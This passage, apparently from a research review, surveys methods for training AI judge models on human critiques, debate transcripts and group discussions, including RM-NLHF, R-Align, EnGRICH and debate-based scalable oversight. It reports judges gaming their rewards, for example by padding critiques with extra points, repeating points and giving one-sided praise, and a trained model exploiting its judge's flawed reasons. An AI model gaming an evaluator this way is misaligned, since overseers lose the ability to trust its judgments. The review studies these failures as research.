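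Descriptions of planted bugs are a more promising kind of human text. Someone who plants a bug knows what is wrong with the code, so the description doesn't depend on how carefully they read it or how well they remember a decision. McAleese and colleagues suggest having models plant bugs too as a next step. The main risk is that planted bugs differ from natural ones. Before the researchers added the search over candidate critiques, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

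## Rewarding judge models for giving the reasons people gave

A developer can also reward a judge model for making the same points as a human critique. The judge doesn't have to learn the person's phrasing, which may have been the main obstacle when researchers trained models on people's written solutions. Four papers from 2026 tested versions of this idea, and all reported that it produced better judges than training on outcomes alone.

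### Right verdicts for bad reasons

A judge that compares two answers has only two possible verdicts, so it can be right by luck much more easily than a model solving a mathematics problem. Suppose a judge finds the real difference in 60 of 100 pairs and guesses in the other 40. It will be right about 80 times, and a quarter of those right verdicts will be guesses. Outcome-only training rewards these guesses, and whatever reasons the judge wrote for them, as much as the sound verdicts.

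Wang, Wang and colleagues, who developed RM-NLHF, measured how often judges are right for bad reasons. They compared judges' critiques with human critiques from HelpSteer3 and counted a critique as flawed if its main points overlapped too little with the person's. The share of right verdicts that came with a flawed critique (the rate of outcome-process inconsistency) was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter judge. On competition mathematics, Gemini judged that the same models almost never reached a right answer through an invalid solution. The experts who checked older models' solutions for ProcessBench found many more such cases.

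The rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also used HelpSteer3, but with different reference reasons and a different checker, and reported a rate of 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of 26%. Its lowest rate, 5.6%, was for Gemini 3 Pro, which also compiled the reference reasons and did the checking. A critique can also count as flawed for making a good point that the person missed. So the problem seems to be common, but its exact rate is unknown.

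*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asked for ads for a product called Tips, based on the idea of playing your game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. People preferred the second of two sets of ads. The second set left out the idea of playing in advance, but the first used hashtags, ran over 100 characters and never named the product.

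Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose the second set. The reasons o3-mini gave were the set's emoji, its clear labels and a heading with the claim that the ads were under 100 characters. The reasons o3 gave were that the first set broke the limit and left out the name. It matched three of the people's four points, and o3-mini matched none. The fourth point, that hashtags are inappropriate in ads, is a matter of taste, but o3 still lost a quarter of its marks for omitting it.

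A judge's bad reasons may do harm even when its verdicts are right. Lai and colleagues compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which agreed with HelpSteer3's verdicts 74.1% and 74.7% of the time. When the verdicts were right, RRM-32B's reasons failed the check 59% of the time, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. They then used each judge to train a copy of the same model. The copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests, while the other copy's test results collapsed even as its scores from RRM-32B kept rising. This is consistent with the model learning to exploit its judge's bad reasons, but the two judges also differ in other ways.

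### From a human critique to a reward

RM-NLHF turns a human critique into a reward in five steps:

1. The judge reads a request and two answers, then writes a critique and a verdict. It does this eight times.
2. Another AI model, GPT-5 mini, picks out the main arguments in the judge's critique and in the person's. A main argument is one strong enough to settle the choice alone. If the person found a fatal error, only that error counts.
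3. GPT-5 mini matches the two sets of arguments. Matching arguments must make the same point about the same answer, and each can match only once.
4. The matches give a score called F1. It combines precision (P), the share of the judge's arguments that match, with recall (R), the share of the person's arguments that the judge found: F1 = 2PR / (P + R).
5. A wrong verdict earns 0 and a right one earns 1. A right verdict with an F1 above 0.5 earns 1 + λ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses.

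In the oxygen task, the person's main arguments might be the lower-case letters and the error about respiration. If the judge mentions respiration and the winning answer's friendly tone, precision and recall are both 0.5, so F1 is also 0.5 and just misses the bonus. But if GPT-5 mini classifies the respiration error as fatal, that error becomes the person's only main argument. Recall then rises to 1 and F1 to 0.67, so the same critique earns the bonus. The reward can therefore depend on whether GPT-5 mini classifies an error as fatal.

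A checker model judges a critique much more accurately when it has a human critique for comparison. Wang, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect and tested several ways of predicting the labels. When they asked GPT-5 mini directly whether each critique was correct, its answers matched 49% of the labels. When it instead compared each critique's main arguments with those of a human critique, it matched 86%. The same change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 73% to 92%. With only 49 critiques, GPT-5 mini's true accuracy using the human critique could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 93%.

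The judges also learned to game the reward. When it depended only on recall, they listed far too many points, since extra points could raise the score but never lower it. When it used F1, they repeated the same point over and over after enough training. The researchers then told GPT-5 mini to check for repetition first and give a score of zero if it found any.

Most training data have no human critiques. In the main RM-NLHF experiment, only 36,255 of 164,062 pairs had one. In a smaller trial, offering the bonus on pairs with critiques and rewarding only the verdict on the rest worked worse than offering no bonus at all. So the researchers trained another model to predict the reward, using the pairs with human critiques, and used its predictions on the others. They kept updating this model as the judge changed, because otherwise its predictions became less accurate.

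### Three other ways to reward reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, split people's reasons into short, specific points and dropped vague remarks. The judge lists its own reasons in order of importance, and an AI matcher called MetaJudge pairs them with the human points. The judge's rationale consistency is the share of human points it recovers. The best of 19 leading models from the year before the paper recovered only about 40%.

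Their training reward also depends on the order of the judge's reasons. For each reason that matches a human point, the score includes the share of reasons up to and including that one that match. The sum of these shares is divided by the number of human points. Suppose there are four human points, and the judge's first and third reasons match. The score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42. If the fourth and fifth reasons match instead, it is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4, or about 0.16. This rewards the judge for putting its most important reasons first. The score is then multiplied by 1 if the verdict is right or 0 if it is wrong.

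R-Align gives the judge a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and an AI checker finds that its critique covers the key reasons in a reference critique, and 0 otherwise. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the reference critiques after seeing the right verdict. The only exception was HelpSteer3, for which it summarised reasons that people had given.

*EnGRICH*, from October 2026, addresses the shortage of human critiques differently. A large model first turns 12,000 human critiques into short lists of points. A second model learns to write such lists from the request and the two answers alone, so it can also produce them for pairs that no person has critiqued. A third model compares the judge's critique with the list and labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect, where incorrect means that the critique contradicts it. If m points match, u are missing and e are incorrect, the score is

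2m / (2m + u + 2e)

With three points matched, one missing and one incorrect, the score is 6 / (6 + 1 + 2), or about 0.67. If the judge had left out the incorrect point, the score would have been 6 / 8, or 0.75. A right verdict earns 1 plus half the score, so with a score of 0.67 the reward is about 1.33.

Points that aren't on the list don't affect this score, so a judge could invent a fault without being penalized. Under RM-NLHF, an invented main argument would lower precision. The missing penalty is a serious gap because invented faults were the main weakness of CriticGPT.

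All four methods give a wrong verdict a reward of 0. They differ most in how they reward a right verdict with none of the expected reasons.

| Method | Right verdict, no matching reasons | Right verdict, best possible reasons | Source of the reference reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-NLHF | 1 | 1 + λ | People |
| Rationale consistency | 0 | 1 | People, with an AI model's editing |
| R-Align | 0 | 1 | Mostly Gemini 3 Pro |
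| EnGRICH | 1 | 1.5 | A model that learned from people's critiques |

Rewarding reasons also lets a judge learn from more pairs. If all eight verdicts on a pair are right, outcome-only training gives every attempt the same reward, so the judge learns nothing from that pair. EnGRICH can still reinforce the attempts with better critiques. If all eight verdicts are wrong, EnGRICH shows the judge the list of points and the labels for one of its critiques, without revealing the right verdict, and lets it try again. If the new verdict is right, the new attempt replaces the old one.

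### What outcome-only training does to a judge's reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained two judges at each of two sizes, changing only the reward. The average score on RM-Bench and JudgeBench rose from 76.8% with outcome-only training to 82.9% with the combined reward for the 14-billion-parameter judges, and from 80.3% to 84.6% for the 30-billion-parameter judges. In most of the pairs of answers in these tests, one answer contains a verifiable error, so the gains are good evidence that the judges became better at finding errors. Better predictions of annotators' tastes can't fully explain them.

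The researchers found that 18% of the judge's reasons praised one answer without comparing it with the other before training, and 62% did after outcome-only training. The judge seems to have often picked a winner and then praised it, since nothing in the reward favoured checking the details. Its rationale consistency fell from 25% to 21%, even though its verdicts improved about as fast as those of the judge trained with the combined reward.

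With the combined reward, rationale consistency rose to 37% and one-sided praise fell to 0.05%. Part of that fall may come from the instructions for splitting people's reasons into lists of points, which were to keep only problems and errors. Praise could therefore rarely match anything on the lists, and a judge would learn to avoid it even where it was deserved. This doesn't explain the increase from 18% to 62%, because outcome-only training didn't use the lists.

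Lai and colleagues found a similar but less consistent pattern. For a 14-billion-parameter judge, outcome-only training raised the share of right verdicts with bad reasons on HelpSteer3 from 40.0% to 46.9%, while R-Align lowered it to 29.2%. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, outcome-only training lowered it slightly, from 45.8% to 44.6%, and R-Align lowered it to 34.6%. In these experiments, outcome-only training either made the judge's reasons worse or improved them only slightly.

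In RM-NLHF's own comparison, adding the reward for reasons increased the average score on seven tests by 1.9 points, from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, which doesn't match the seven results.) The wording of the critiques changed more. The judge trained with the reward for reasons used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the outcome-only judge. It used words like "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, and words like "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

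The Qwen team calls right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", which is confusing. In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that has its own goals and behaves well during training so that developers won't change them. None of these experiments tested for such goals. A judge that praises the winner because praise doesn't lower its reward is taking a shortcut, which doesn't require any intent to deceive.

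### Copying critiques compared with rewarding them

*EnGRICH* provides the most useful comparison for the acquisition premise, which includes a judge trained to copy the same human critiques. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B in several ways and averaged their scores over seven tests.

| Training | Pairs used | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Copying human critiques | 12,000 | 61.4 | 65.2 |
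| Outcome-only | 60,000 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Rationale consistency | 12,000 | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Copying made Qwen3-4B slightly worse than it was without training, but improved Gemma3-12B by 2.1 points. Much of Gemma's gain came from one test, RewardBench 2, where its score rose from 44.1% to 52.9%. Qwen's score on that test fell from 52.3% to 46.2%. Perhaps copying helps a model that is unfamiliar with the task and harms one that already does it fairly well, but two models are too few to tell.

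The comparison between copying and the other methods isn't fair, because the amounts of data differ. The copying judge was trained on almost 12,000 critiques, three times each, all from HelpSteer3. The outcome-only judge was trained once on 60,000 pairs, including pairs about mathematics, safety and fiction. Some of its advantage on tests of those subjects may come from training on more examples of them.

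The comparison between copying and rationale consistency is fairer because both used only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques. Rewarding the judge for giving people's reasons beat copying by 4.5 points on Qwen3-4B and 1.4 on Gemma3-12B. On Qwen3-4B, it also did about as well as outcome-only training with five times as many pairs. The reasons may have made up for having fewer pairs, or the extra pairs may have added little. An outcome-only run on the same 12,000 pairs would help settle which.

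RM-NLHF barely differed from outcome-only training in these runs, scoring 0.3 points higher on Qwen3-4B and 0.2 points lower on Gemma3-12B. The RM-NLHF paper reported a larger gain with different models, about three times as many human critiques and longer training. The EnGRICH team ran all the rival methods themselves and had less reason to tune them carefully than to tune their own. Still, RM-NLHF needs more testing, since it helped in its inventors' experiments but not in these. EnGRICH is too new for other teams to have tested it.

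EnGRICH was the only method that clearly beat outcome-only training on both models. Removing only the reward for reasons lowered its average by 2.3 points on Qwen3-4B and 2.2 on Gemma3-12B. Removing only the second attempts lowered it by about one point on each.

Another of these tests showed that what the list-writing model learned from the human critiques at the start was not enough to produce the gain. That model first learns from the critiques, then keeps learning while the judge trains, when it is rewarded for lists that give higher scores to critiques with correct verdicts. When the researchers stopped its training after the first stage, the averages fell to 66.2 on Qwen3-4B and 66.7 on Gemma3-12B, about the same as for outcome-only training. The human critiques did contribute, because results improved as the researchers raised the number available from none to 12,000.

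### Whether the judges gained better judgment

A judge model can match people's reasons more often without judging better. In all these methods, another AI model decides what counts as a match, and its decisions depend on its instructions. *EnGRICH* measured agreement with human critiques in two ways, both with GPT-5.5 as the matcher, and got very different results for the same Gemma judge. By RM-NLHF's measure, which considers only main arguments, 83% of the judge's correct verdicts had acceptable reasons. When GPT-5.5 instead split the critiques into small points and compared them all, the average F1 was only 0.19.

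Wang, Liu and colleagues checked their matcher by repeating the measurement with a second AI model, which gave nearly identical scores. This agreement rules out quirks of one matcher, but not mistakes that both make, such as accepting a vague paraphrase. Training would reward a judge model for exploiting those shared mistakes.

The reasons people write down are also incomplete. In the oxygen task, the second list recommends exercise, which consumes oxygen just as respiration does. The written reason doesn't mention this, so a judge that based its verdict on exercise would be right but get no credit for its reason, and under R-Align it would get no reward at all. A judge trained this way learns to pass over faults that annotators usually miss. Annotators may also have made up their reasons after deciding, which a method that compares only texts can't detect.

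Lai and colleagues acknowledge that strict matching could punish valid reasons, but think this rarely happens in practice. They argue that the strongest models seldom fail the check, which suggests there is usually one correct explanation. However, other leading models may pass because they notice and overlook the same things as Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote most of the reference reasons.

Five of EnGRICH's seven tests also measure agreement with people, using human preferences as the right answers. One of them is based on Reddit upvotes on short stories. With Qwen3-4B, the judge improved at finding errors but improved more at predicting preferences. Its largest gains over outcome-only training, 6.4 and 5.1 points, were on two of these five tests. It gained 3.1 and 1.3 points on the remaining two, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, which rely more on verifiable errors.

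Results are more convincing on tasks where programs check the answers automatically. Wang, Wang and colleagues had judges pick the best of eight solutions to each of 164 programming problems. Without a judge, 77.1% of the model's solutions passed all the tests. The outcome-only judge did no better than chance, with 75.0% of its picks passing, while 86.0% of the RM-NLHF judge's picks passed. On mathematics problems, the RM-NLHF judge's lead was much smaller, at 67.6% to 66.0%.

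*EnGRICH* used its judges to train another model, then had a program check whether that model followed instructions exactly. The model scored 84.8% before this training, 83.7% after training with the outcome-only judge and 87.1% after training with the EnGRICH judge. Lai and colleagues also trained models with their judges and averaged the results of eight tests. The average was 53.9 before training and reached 59.1 with an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge, 59.4 with the outcome-only version and 61.7 with the R-Align version. Outcome-only training made that judge's verdicts slightly more accurate but made the judge hardly any more useful for training other models.

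The judges' improvement at giving people's reasons transferred only weakly to a new subject. The Qwen team tested its judge on 207 pairs of creative writing, with reasons from a different group of annotators. Rationale consistency rose from 23.9% before training to 25.3%, compared with a rise of 12 percentage points on data like that used in training. The reward may have helped more by preventing a decline, since outcome-only training lowered consistency on creative writing to 16.8%. A model trained with the new judge also scored 69.1% on a creative writing test, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the outcome-only judge, but an AI model graded that test.

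It is also unclear whether the reasons need to come from people. R-Align got good results with reasons written mostly by Gemini, and Wang, Wang and colleagues concede that human critiques may be unnecessary. Developers could test this directly by training the same judge twice on the same pairs, once with people's reasons as the reference and once with a capable model's. If the results were equal, the benefit would come from having any reasonable list of points to check against, and developers could stop paying people to write reasons.

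The Qwen team also tried rewarding the judge only for its reasons. The judge learned to list reasons that matched people's, but gave verdicts that didn't follow from them. If its written reasons determined its verdicts, better reasons should have led to better verdicts. Also requiring the right verdict fixes the visible contradiction, but a judge could still learn separately which points annotators tend to mention and which answers they tend to prefer. Researchers could check for this as they could with annotators, by correcting the fault the judge calls decisive and seeing whether its verdict changes.

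## Training on debate transcripts and group discussions

The rationales and critiques discussed so far each come from one person with no opponent. A debate transcript also contains objections and replies, and it can show how a judge's confidence changed from one to the next. If good judgment depends on weighing objections, a transcript should be a better record of it than a single rationale.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gives an example in which two copies of an AI model debate why a family in a short story is travelling. One argues that the family are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and quotes a character's plan to build a community and have many children. The other argues that the family want to make money, and quotes the grandfather on his fortune. Each then objects that the other has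 misread its quotation. A rationale for just one of the answers could have left out the quotation supporting the other.

Because debaters argue for assigned answers, a model that copies their speeches learns to defend any answer, which is a different skill from finding the right one.

Developers can use these records to train debater models, which write speeches, or judge models, which read the speeches and give a verdict. They can also train a model to imitate a whole discussion, including the moments when participants change their minds.

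### Human debates about short stories

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran debates with 19 participants, mostly undergraduates from New York University's debate team, who served as both debaters and judges. The questions were about science fiction stories roughly 28,000 characters long. Two debaters read the story, and one argued for the right answer while the other argued for a wrong one. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine.

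The judge gave a probability for each answer at the start and after every round, could question the debaters, and decided when to stop. The judge's final score was

log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued the debate)

Under this rule, judges can expect the best score by reporting their real confidence. A judge who is 70% sure can expect a score of about −0.88 for reporting 70%, before the deduction for length, but only −1.10 for reporting 90%, because the rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Judges therefore had an incentive to report honestly while they were still deciding, an incentive that annotators who write rationales afterwards usually lack. But the probabilities don't show which argument changed a judge's mind, since the judge saw both debaters' speeches from a round together.

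Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates. For comparison, Michael and colleagues ran 96 consultancies, in which the judge questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 74% of these. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the researchers added consultancies partway through the project, when the mix of participants had changed. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges did about equally well in debates (78%) and consultancies (80%).

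A model could also learn the judges' mistakes. Among the roughly 24 debates they got wrong, they missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% and stopped after a single round in 25%. When they were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time. A model that accurately predicted their probabilities would be overconfident too.

Michael and colleagues proposed training an AI judge on records of debates judged by people. Skilled human judges would first practise giving accurate probabilities, then judge debates on many subjects. The AI judge would learn to predict the right answers, the human judges' probabilities, or a mixture of the two. AI debaters would then learn by trying to convince the AI judge, while people kept checking its judgments on new subjects.

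Training an AI judge to predict human judges' probabilities has two advantages over training it to predict the right answers. It works for questions whose answers nobody has established, and it may keep the AI judge from ignoring the debate. A language model may already have read the stories, which are in the public domain, and could answer from memory, while the human judges had to rely on what the debaters told them. Michael and colleagues weren't sure that predicting the human judges' probabilities would be enough to make the AI judge rely on the debate too.

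In this proposal, the AI judge reads the debaters' arguments and learns to predict the number a person would give after reading them, not to copy anyone's reasoning. The human judge's thinking appears only in that number and in any questions they asked, so the AI judge could learn to predict the number without weighing the arguments as the person did.

### Human transcripts and self-play

Arnesen and colleagues carried out much of this plan a year later, using questions from the same collection of stories. They trained a judge and a debater separately, with a different kind of human input for each.

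| Stage | Model | Training data | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the judge | GPT-4 Turbo | 851 debate and 760 consultancy transcripts | Verdicts and confidence |
| Copying speeches | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 2,574 speeches | 564 speeches from 97 debates (GPT-4 wrote the rest) |
| Self-play | The same Llama model | 15,024 pairs of its own speeches | Nothing directly, since the trained judge scored them |

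Before training, the AI judge agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, although consultants argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. Training on human judgments made it more accurate and its confidence more realistic, even though roughly 10% of those judgments may have been wrong. This is good evidence that a model can learn something useful from how people judge debates, but it doesn't show that the model learned how they reasoned, because it only had to reproduce their verdicts and confidence.

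In self-play, the debater argued against a copy of itself. At each turn it wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each. The trained judge's confidence at the end of each continuation determined that version's score, and training made the higher-scoring version more likely. At this stage the debater learned by trying to convince a judge that had learned from people, not by copying human speeches.

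The debater won 31% of its debates against other versions of itself after only copying speeches, and 67% after self-play. The judge's accuracy also rose by four percentage points, although nobody had trained the debater to make the judge accurate. The debater had learned to quote almost twice as many words from the story, which gave the judge more evidence. Consultants given the same kind of training became more persuasive without making the judge more accurate.

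The debater started by copying speeches, only 22% of which came from people, so the separate effect of the human speeches is unclear. The improvement in debating came from self-play. People's judgments probably mattered more than their speeches, because the judge trained on those judgments scored every speech in self-play.

The objections and replies seem to have mattered little. The judge was about as accurate after debates with one speech per side, which left no chance to reply, as after longer ones. Across all versions of the debaters and consultants, its accuracy averaged 77% in debates and 75% when it read the arguments of two consultants who never saw each other's speeches. Most of the benefit apparently came from seeing evidence for both answers. A developer could also get such evidence by asking two annotators to argue for different verdicts.

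Since then, researchers don't appear to have trained another judge on people's judgments of debates. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports the most notable recent training experiment, which used a weaker Gemini model as the judge and did not train it. In mathematics, a model trained without an opponent quickly learned to exploit this judge, but with debate training the judge's decisions stayed reliable. Debate can therefore help train a model without any human transcripts, at least where a program can check the answers afterwards.

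### AI judges in place of people

Many debate experiments use an AI judge because human judges are slow and expensive. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used AI judges as stand-ins for people on nine sets of questions. The judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies on every type of task, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Debate also usually beat the stronger baseline of letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. On other questions, including mathematics and logic, it helped little or not at all.

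Kenton and colleagues suspected that judging debates was unfamiliar to models trained mostly to answer questions directly. They suggested fine-tuning judges on the task, as Arnesen and colleagues soon did. Kenton's group also found no significant benefit from three rounds of debate over one, further evidence that AI judges gain little from debaters' replies to each other.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (May 2026) reached a more encouraging result in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, where the judge could see both the problem and the proposed answer. One copy of a stronger model proposed and defended an answer, and another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed. The weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct.

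In three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, adding a critic raised the judges' average F1 score for recognising right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong answers. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two pairings, where judges often summarised its objection without checking it. Elasky and colleagues concluded that the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that the judge has to check the critic's claims. They acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. As before, removing the replies made no measurable difference.

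Carro, Mester and colleagues compared AI judges with 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). The questions covered ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, including supersonic passenger aircraft, which some people wrongly believe never existed. About half the participants started with the right general belief about their subject and half with the wrong one. Each participant chose between two specific claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

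People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A conversation with a single consultant made no significant difference. The AI judges in the table were not instructed to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
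| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant, and the result for people is weaker than it looks. The 507 participants were divided among five conditions, and the two percentages match 38 and 53 right answers from 92 people. Debate corrected many of these judges' mistakes, but they were still unreliable. Their final score has a margin of error of about ten points, so they may have done no better than chance.

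Five of the six AI judges in the table were much more accurate than people after the debate, even when the debate had lowered their accuracy. They probably knew many of the facts already, so the debaters had little to add. This makes them useful for answering the questions but poor stand-ins for people, because they don't respond to a debate as someone who lacks those facts would.

Carro and colleagues tried to make AI judges more like people by assigning them a right or wrong general belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy then started near 50%, but debate still didn't improve it. When the model was assigned the wrong belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8%. Some other models did improve, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from 50% to 60% overall. The researchers told each judge to answer from its assigned point of view but to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough, so a judge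 that kept its answer could have been playing its assigned role well.

An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), gave AI judges the profiles and beliefs of particular kinds of people and had them judge claims about COVID-19. The AI judges were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 70.1% for the corresponding people. Their higher accuracy is a reason to use them to get the right answer, but it is a simulation error when they are used to find out whether debate would help people.

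The results of Carro and Elasky are compatible because their tasks and designs differ. A critic of a computer program can name an input that makes the program fail, and the judge can check the claim by working through the code. A judge who reads about aviation policy in the 1970s has no source to check and must rely on memory or whichever debater sounds right. Elasky's critic could also agree with a correct answer, whereas one of Carro's debaters always had to defend a false claim. Elasky and colleagues doubt that their rule applies directly to debates with assigned sides.

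Carro and colleagues didn't train a model, so their results don't show what an AI judge would learn from human transcripts, but they suggest that developers should collect those transcripts from people. A judge trained on AI verdicts will learn how AI models respond to arguments, and on these subjects those models responded differently from people.

### When the correct minority gives way

Carro and colleagues also had AI judges read a debate and then discuss it in panels of three or seven. Some panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4, with different beliefs supplied in their instructions. Others mixed models from three companies. The table shows how often judges in the minority changed their answer, depending on whether they began the discussion with the right or wrong belief.

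| Panel | Correct minority gave way | Mistaken minority gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, judges in a correct minority gave way more often than judges in a mistaken one, although they tended to be more confident. This may be because the mistaken judges stuck more closely to the belief their instructions gave them. The difference between uniform and mixed panels was clear with seven judges but could be due to chance with three. Judges in the mixed panels also had different personal profiles, so the variety of models may not be the only reason those panels did better.

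Developers who treat a discussion's final answer as correct may train models on mistakes. Suppose a developer runs uniform three-judge panels, half with a correct minority and half with a mistaken one. At the rates in the table, about 59% of the minority's changes of mind would be towards the wrong answer. If the developer took agreement as a sign of quality and kept only the discussions that ended in it, most of the new agreements would be wrong. A model trained on them would learn to side with the majority. Wu found that most AI judges abandon a verdict when urged to reconsider, which suggests that many would learn this easily.

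Requiring agreement made the problem worse. When three-judge panels had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%, compared with 54% for panels that voted after the debate. Discussion didn't help the people in the study either. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after they read a debate and was 62% after they discussed it. So a developer who has both the judges' separate verdicts from before the discussion and a record of the discussion would do better to train on the verdicts and use the discussion as a source of arguments to check.

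### Recorded group discussions

People sometimes gain much more from talking. *DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021) recorded 500 groups solving a well-known logic puzzle. Each person sees four cards, such as A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Most people choose A and 4. The right choice is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

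Participants answered a puzzle alone, discussed it in a group chat, and answered again. The share of right answers rose from 11% to 33%. In 43.8% of the groups where somebody ended with the right answer, nobody had started with it. The group talked a correct member out of the right answer in only 4% of all discussions.

Discussion probably worked better here because anyone can check the explanation about the 7 once they hear it. Carro's participants could not check claims about history or policy in the same way. The outcome of a discussion is therefore a better training target when participants can check the winning argument themselves, but in those cases a developer can often check the answer too.

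The conversations may be more valuable than the outcomes, since they sometimes show a group working out an answer that none of its members started with. But the conversations contain few open objections. Of 14,003 messages, the researchers labelled 2,048 as agreement, 111 as disagreement, and 45 as suggestions to consider the opposite. These counts understate how much people objected, because a message that gave an argument was labelled as reasoning even if it also disagreed. Still, if a model were trained to imitate these chats, most of the examples would show people agreeing or proposing answers, and an oversight model needs to learn when to object.

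Karadzhov and colleagues had an existing language model suggest the next question in a chat, without training it to take part in the discussions. Raters ranked its suggestions below questions of the same type picked at random from other discussions. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict whether a group would improve. Given one group that improved and one that didn't, it picked the one that improved about 70% of the time. The classifier relied partly on features such as the number of messages and whether one person dominated, so it may have learned what productive discussions look like without learning what makes an argument good.

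Without training, current models still don't behave like these groups. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave AI agents the participants' original answers and had them discuss the puzzle. In the 45 groups where every human member had spoken, people reached full agreement 51% of the time, compared with 85% for the agents in an ordinary chat mode and 96% in a reasoning mode. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 74% of all the reasoning-mode groups agreed on a wrong answer. A developer who used these agents to produce transcripts cheaply would get far too much agreement, much of it on wrong answers.

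### Learning to imitate a whole discussion

Training on real discussions can reduce this false agreement. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded 2,788 people in groups of four as they discussed controversial statements. Each person gave a private opinion on a six-point scale, exchanged messages with the other three in turn, and gave a private opinion again. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train small models to write each participant's next message, then had the models simulate entire discussions by groups not in the training data.

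Chuang and colleagues measured how much the standard deviation of opinions within a group changed during discussion. Among people, the standard deviation of private opinions fell by 0.10 on average. It fell by 0.34 with an untrained Llama model and by 0.06 with the trained version. The trained model was much closer to people, although its spread of opinions shrank slightly less than theirs. In one discussion, a participant distrusted the mainstream news throughout. The untrained model had that person say they had changed their mind, while the trained model kept the original view.

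This is the most direct evidence that a model can learn from transcripts how people respond to one another. The trained models still made errors in predicting who would change their mind and by how much, especially when they continued from their own earlier messages instead of the real ones. Giving a model information about people may not be enough. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the profiles of real survey respondents, but the agents reproduced neither the group's initial opinions nor how those opinions changed.

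However, a model can become more like people without judging better. One of the statements in Chuang's study was that the position of the planets at birth can influence personality. If a participant kept believing this after hearing good objections, a model that faithfully imitates that participant should do the same. A social scientist would want this from a simulation, but an oversight model should be more responsive to good objections than many of the people it learned from.

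### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) trained a model on group deliberation for a different purpose, to take the place of a human mediator. Participants write their opinions on a social or political question, and the system, called the Habermas Machine, drafts statements that the whole group might endorse. The participants criticise a draft, and the system revises it.

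The researchers collected data from people in several rounds. They used supervised fine-tuning and a reward model to improve the system's statements, aiming for the highest possible group approval. In experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people only shared their opinions.

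This shows that developers can train a useful model on what people write and rate during deliberation. But the model learned to produce statements that people approve of, which is reasonable for finding common ground but risky for finding errors. If everyone in a group shares a mistaken belief, they may prefer a statement that repeats it to one that corrects it. For an oversight model, participants' critiques might be more useful than their ratings, because a critique can name a specific omission or false claim for a developer to check.

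## Whether judgment learned from records extends to cases people cannot judge

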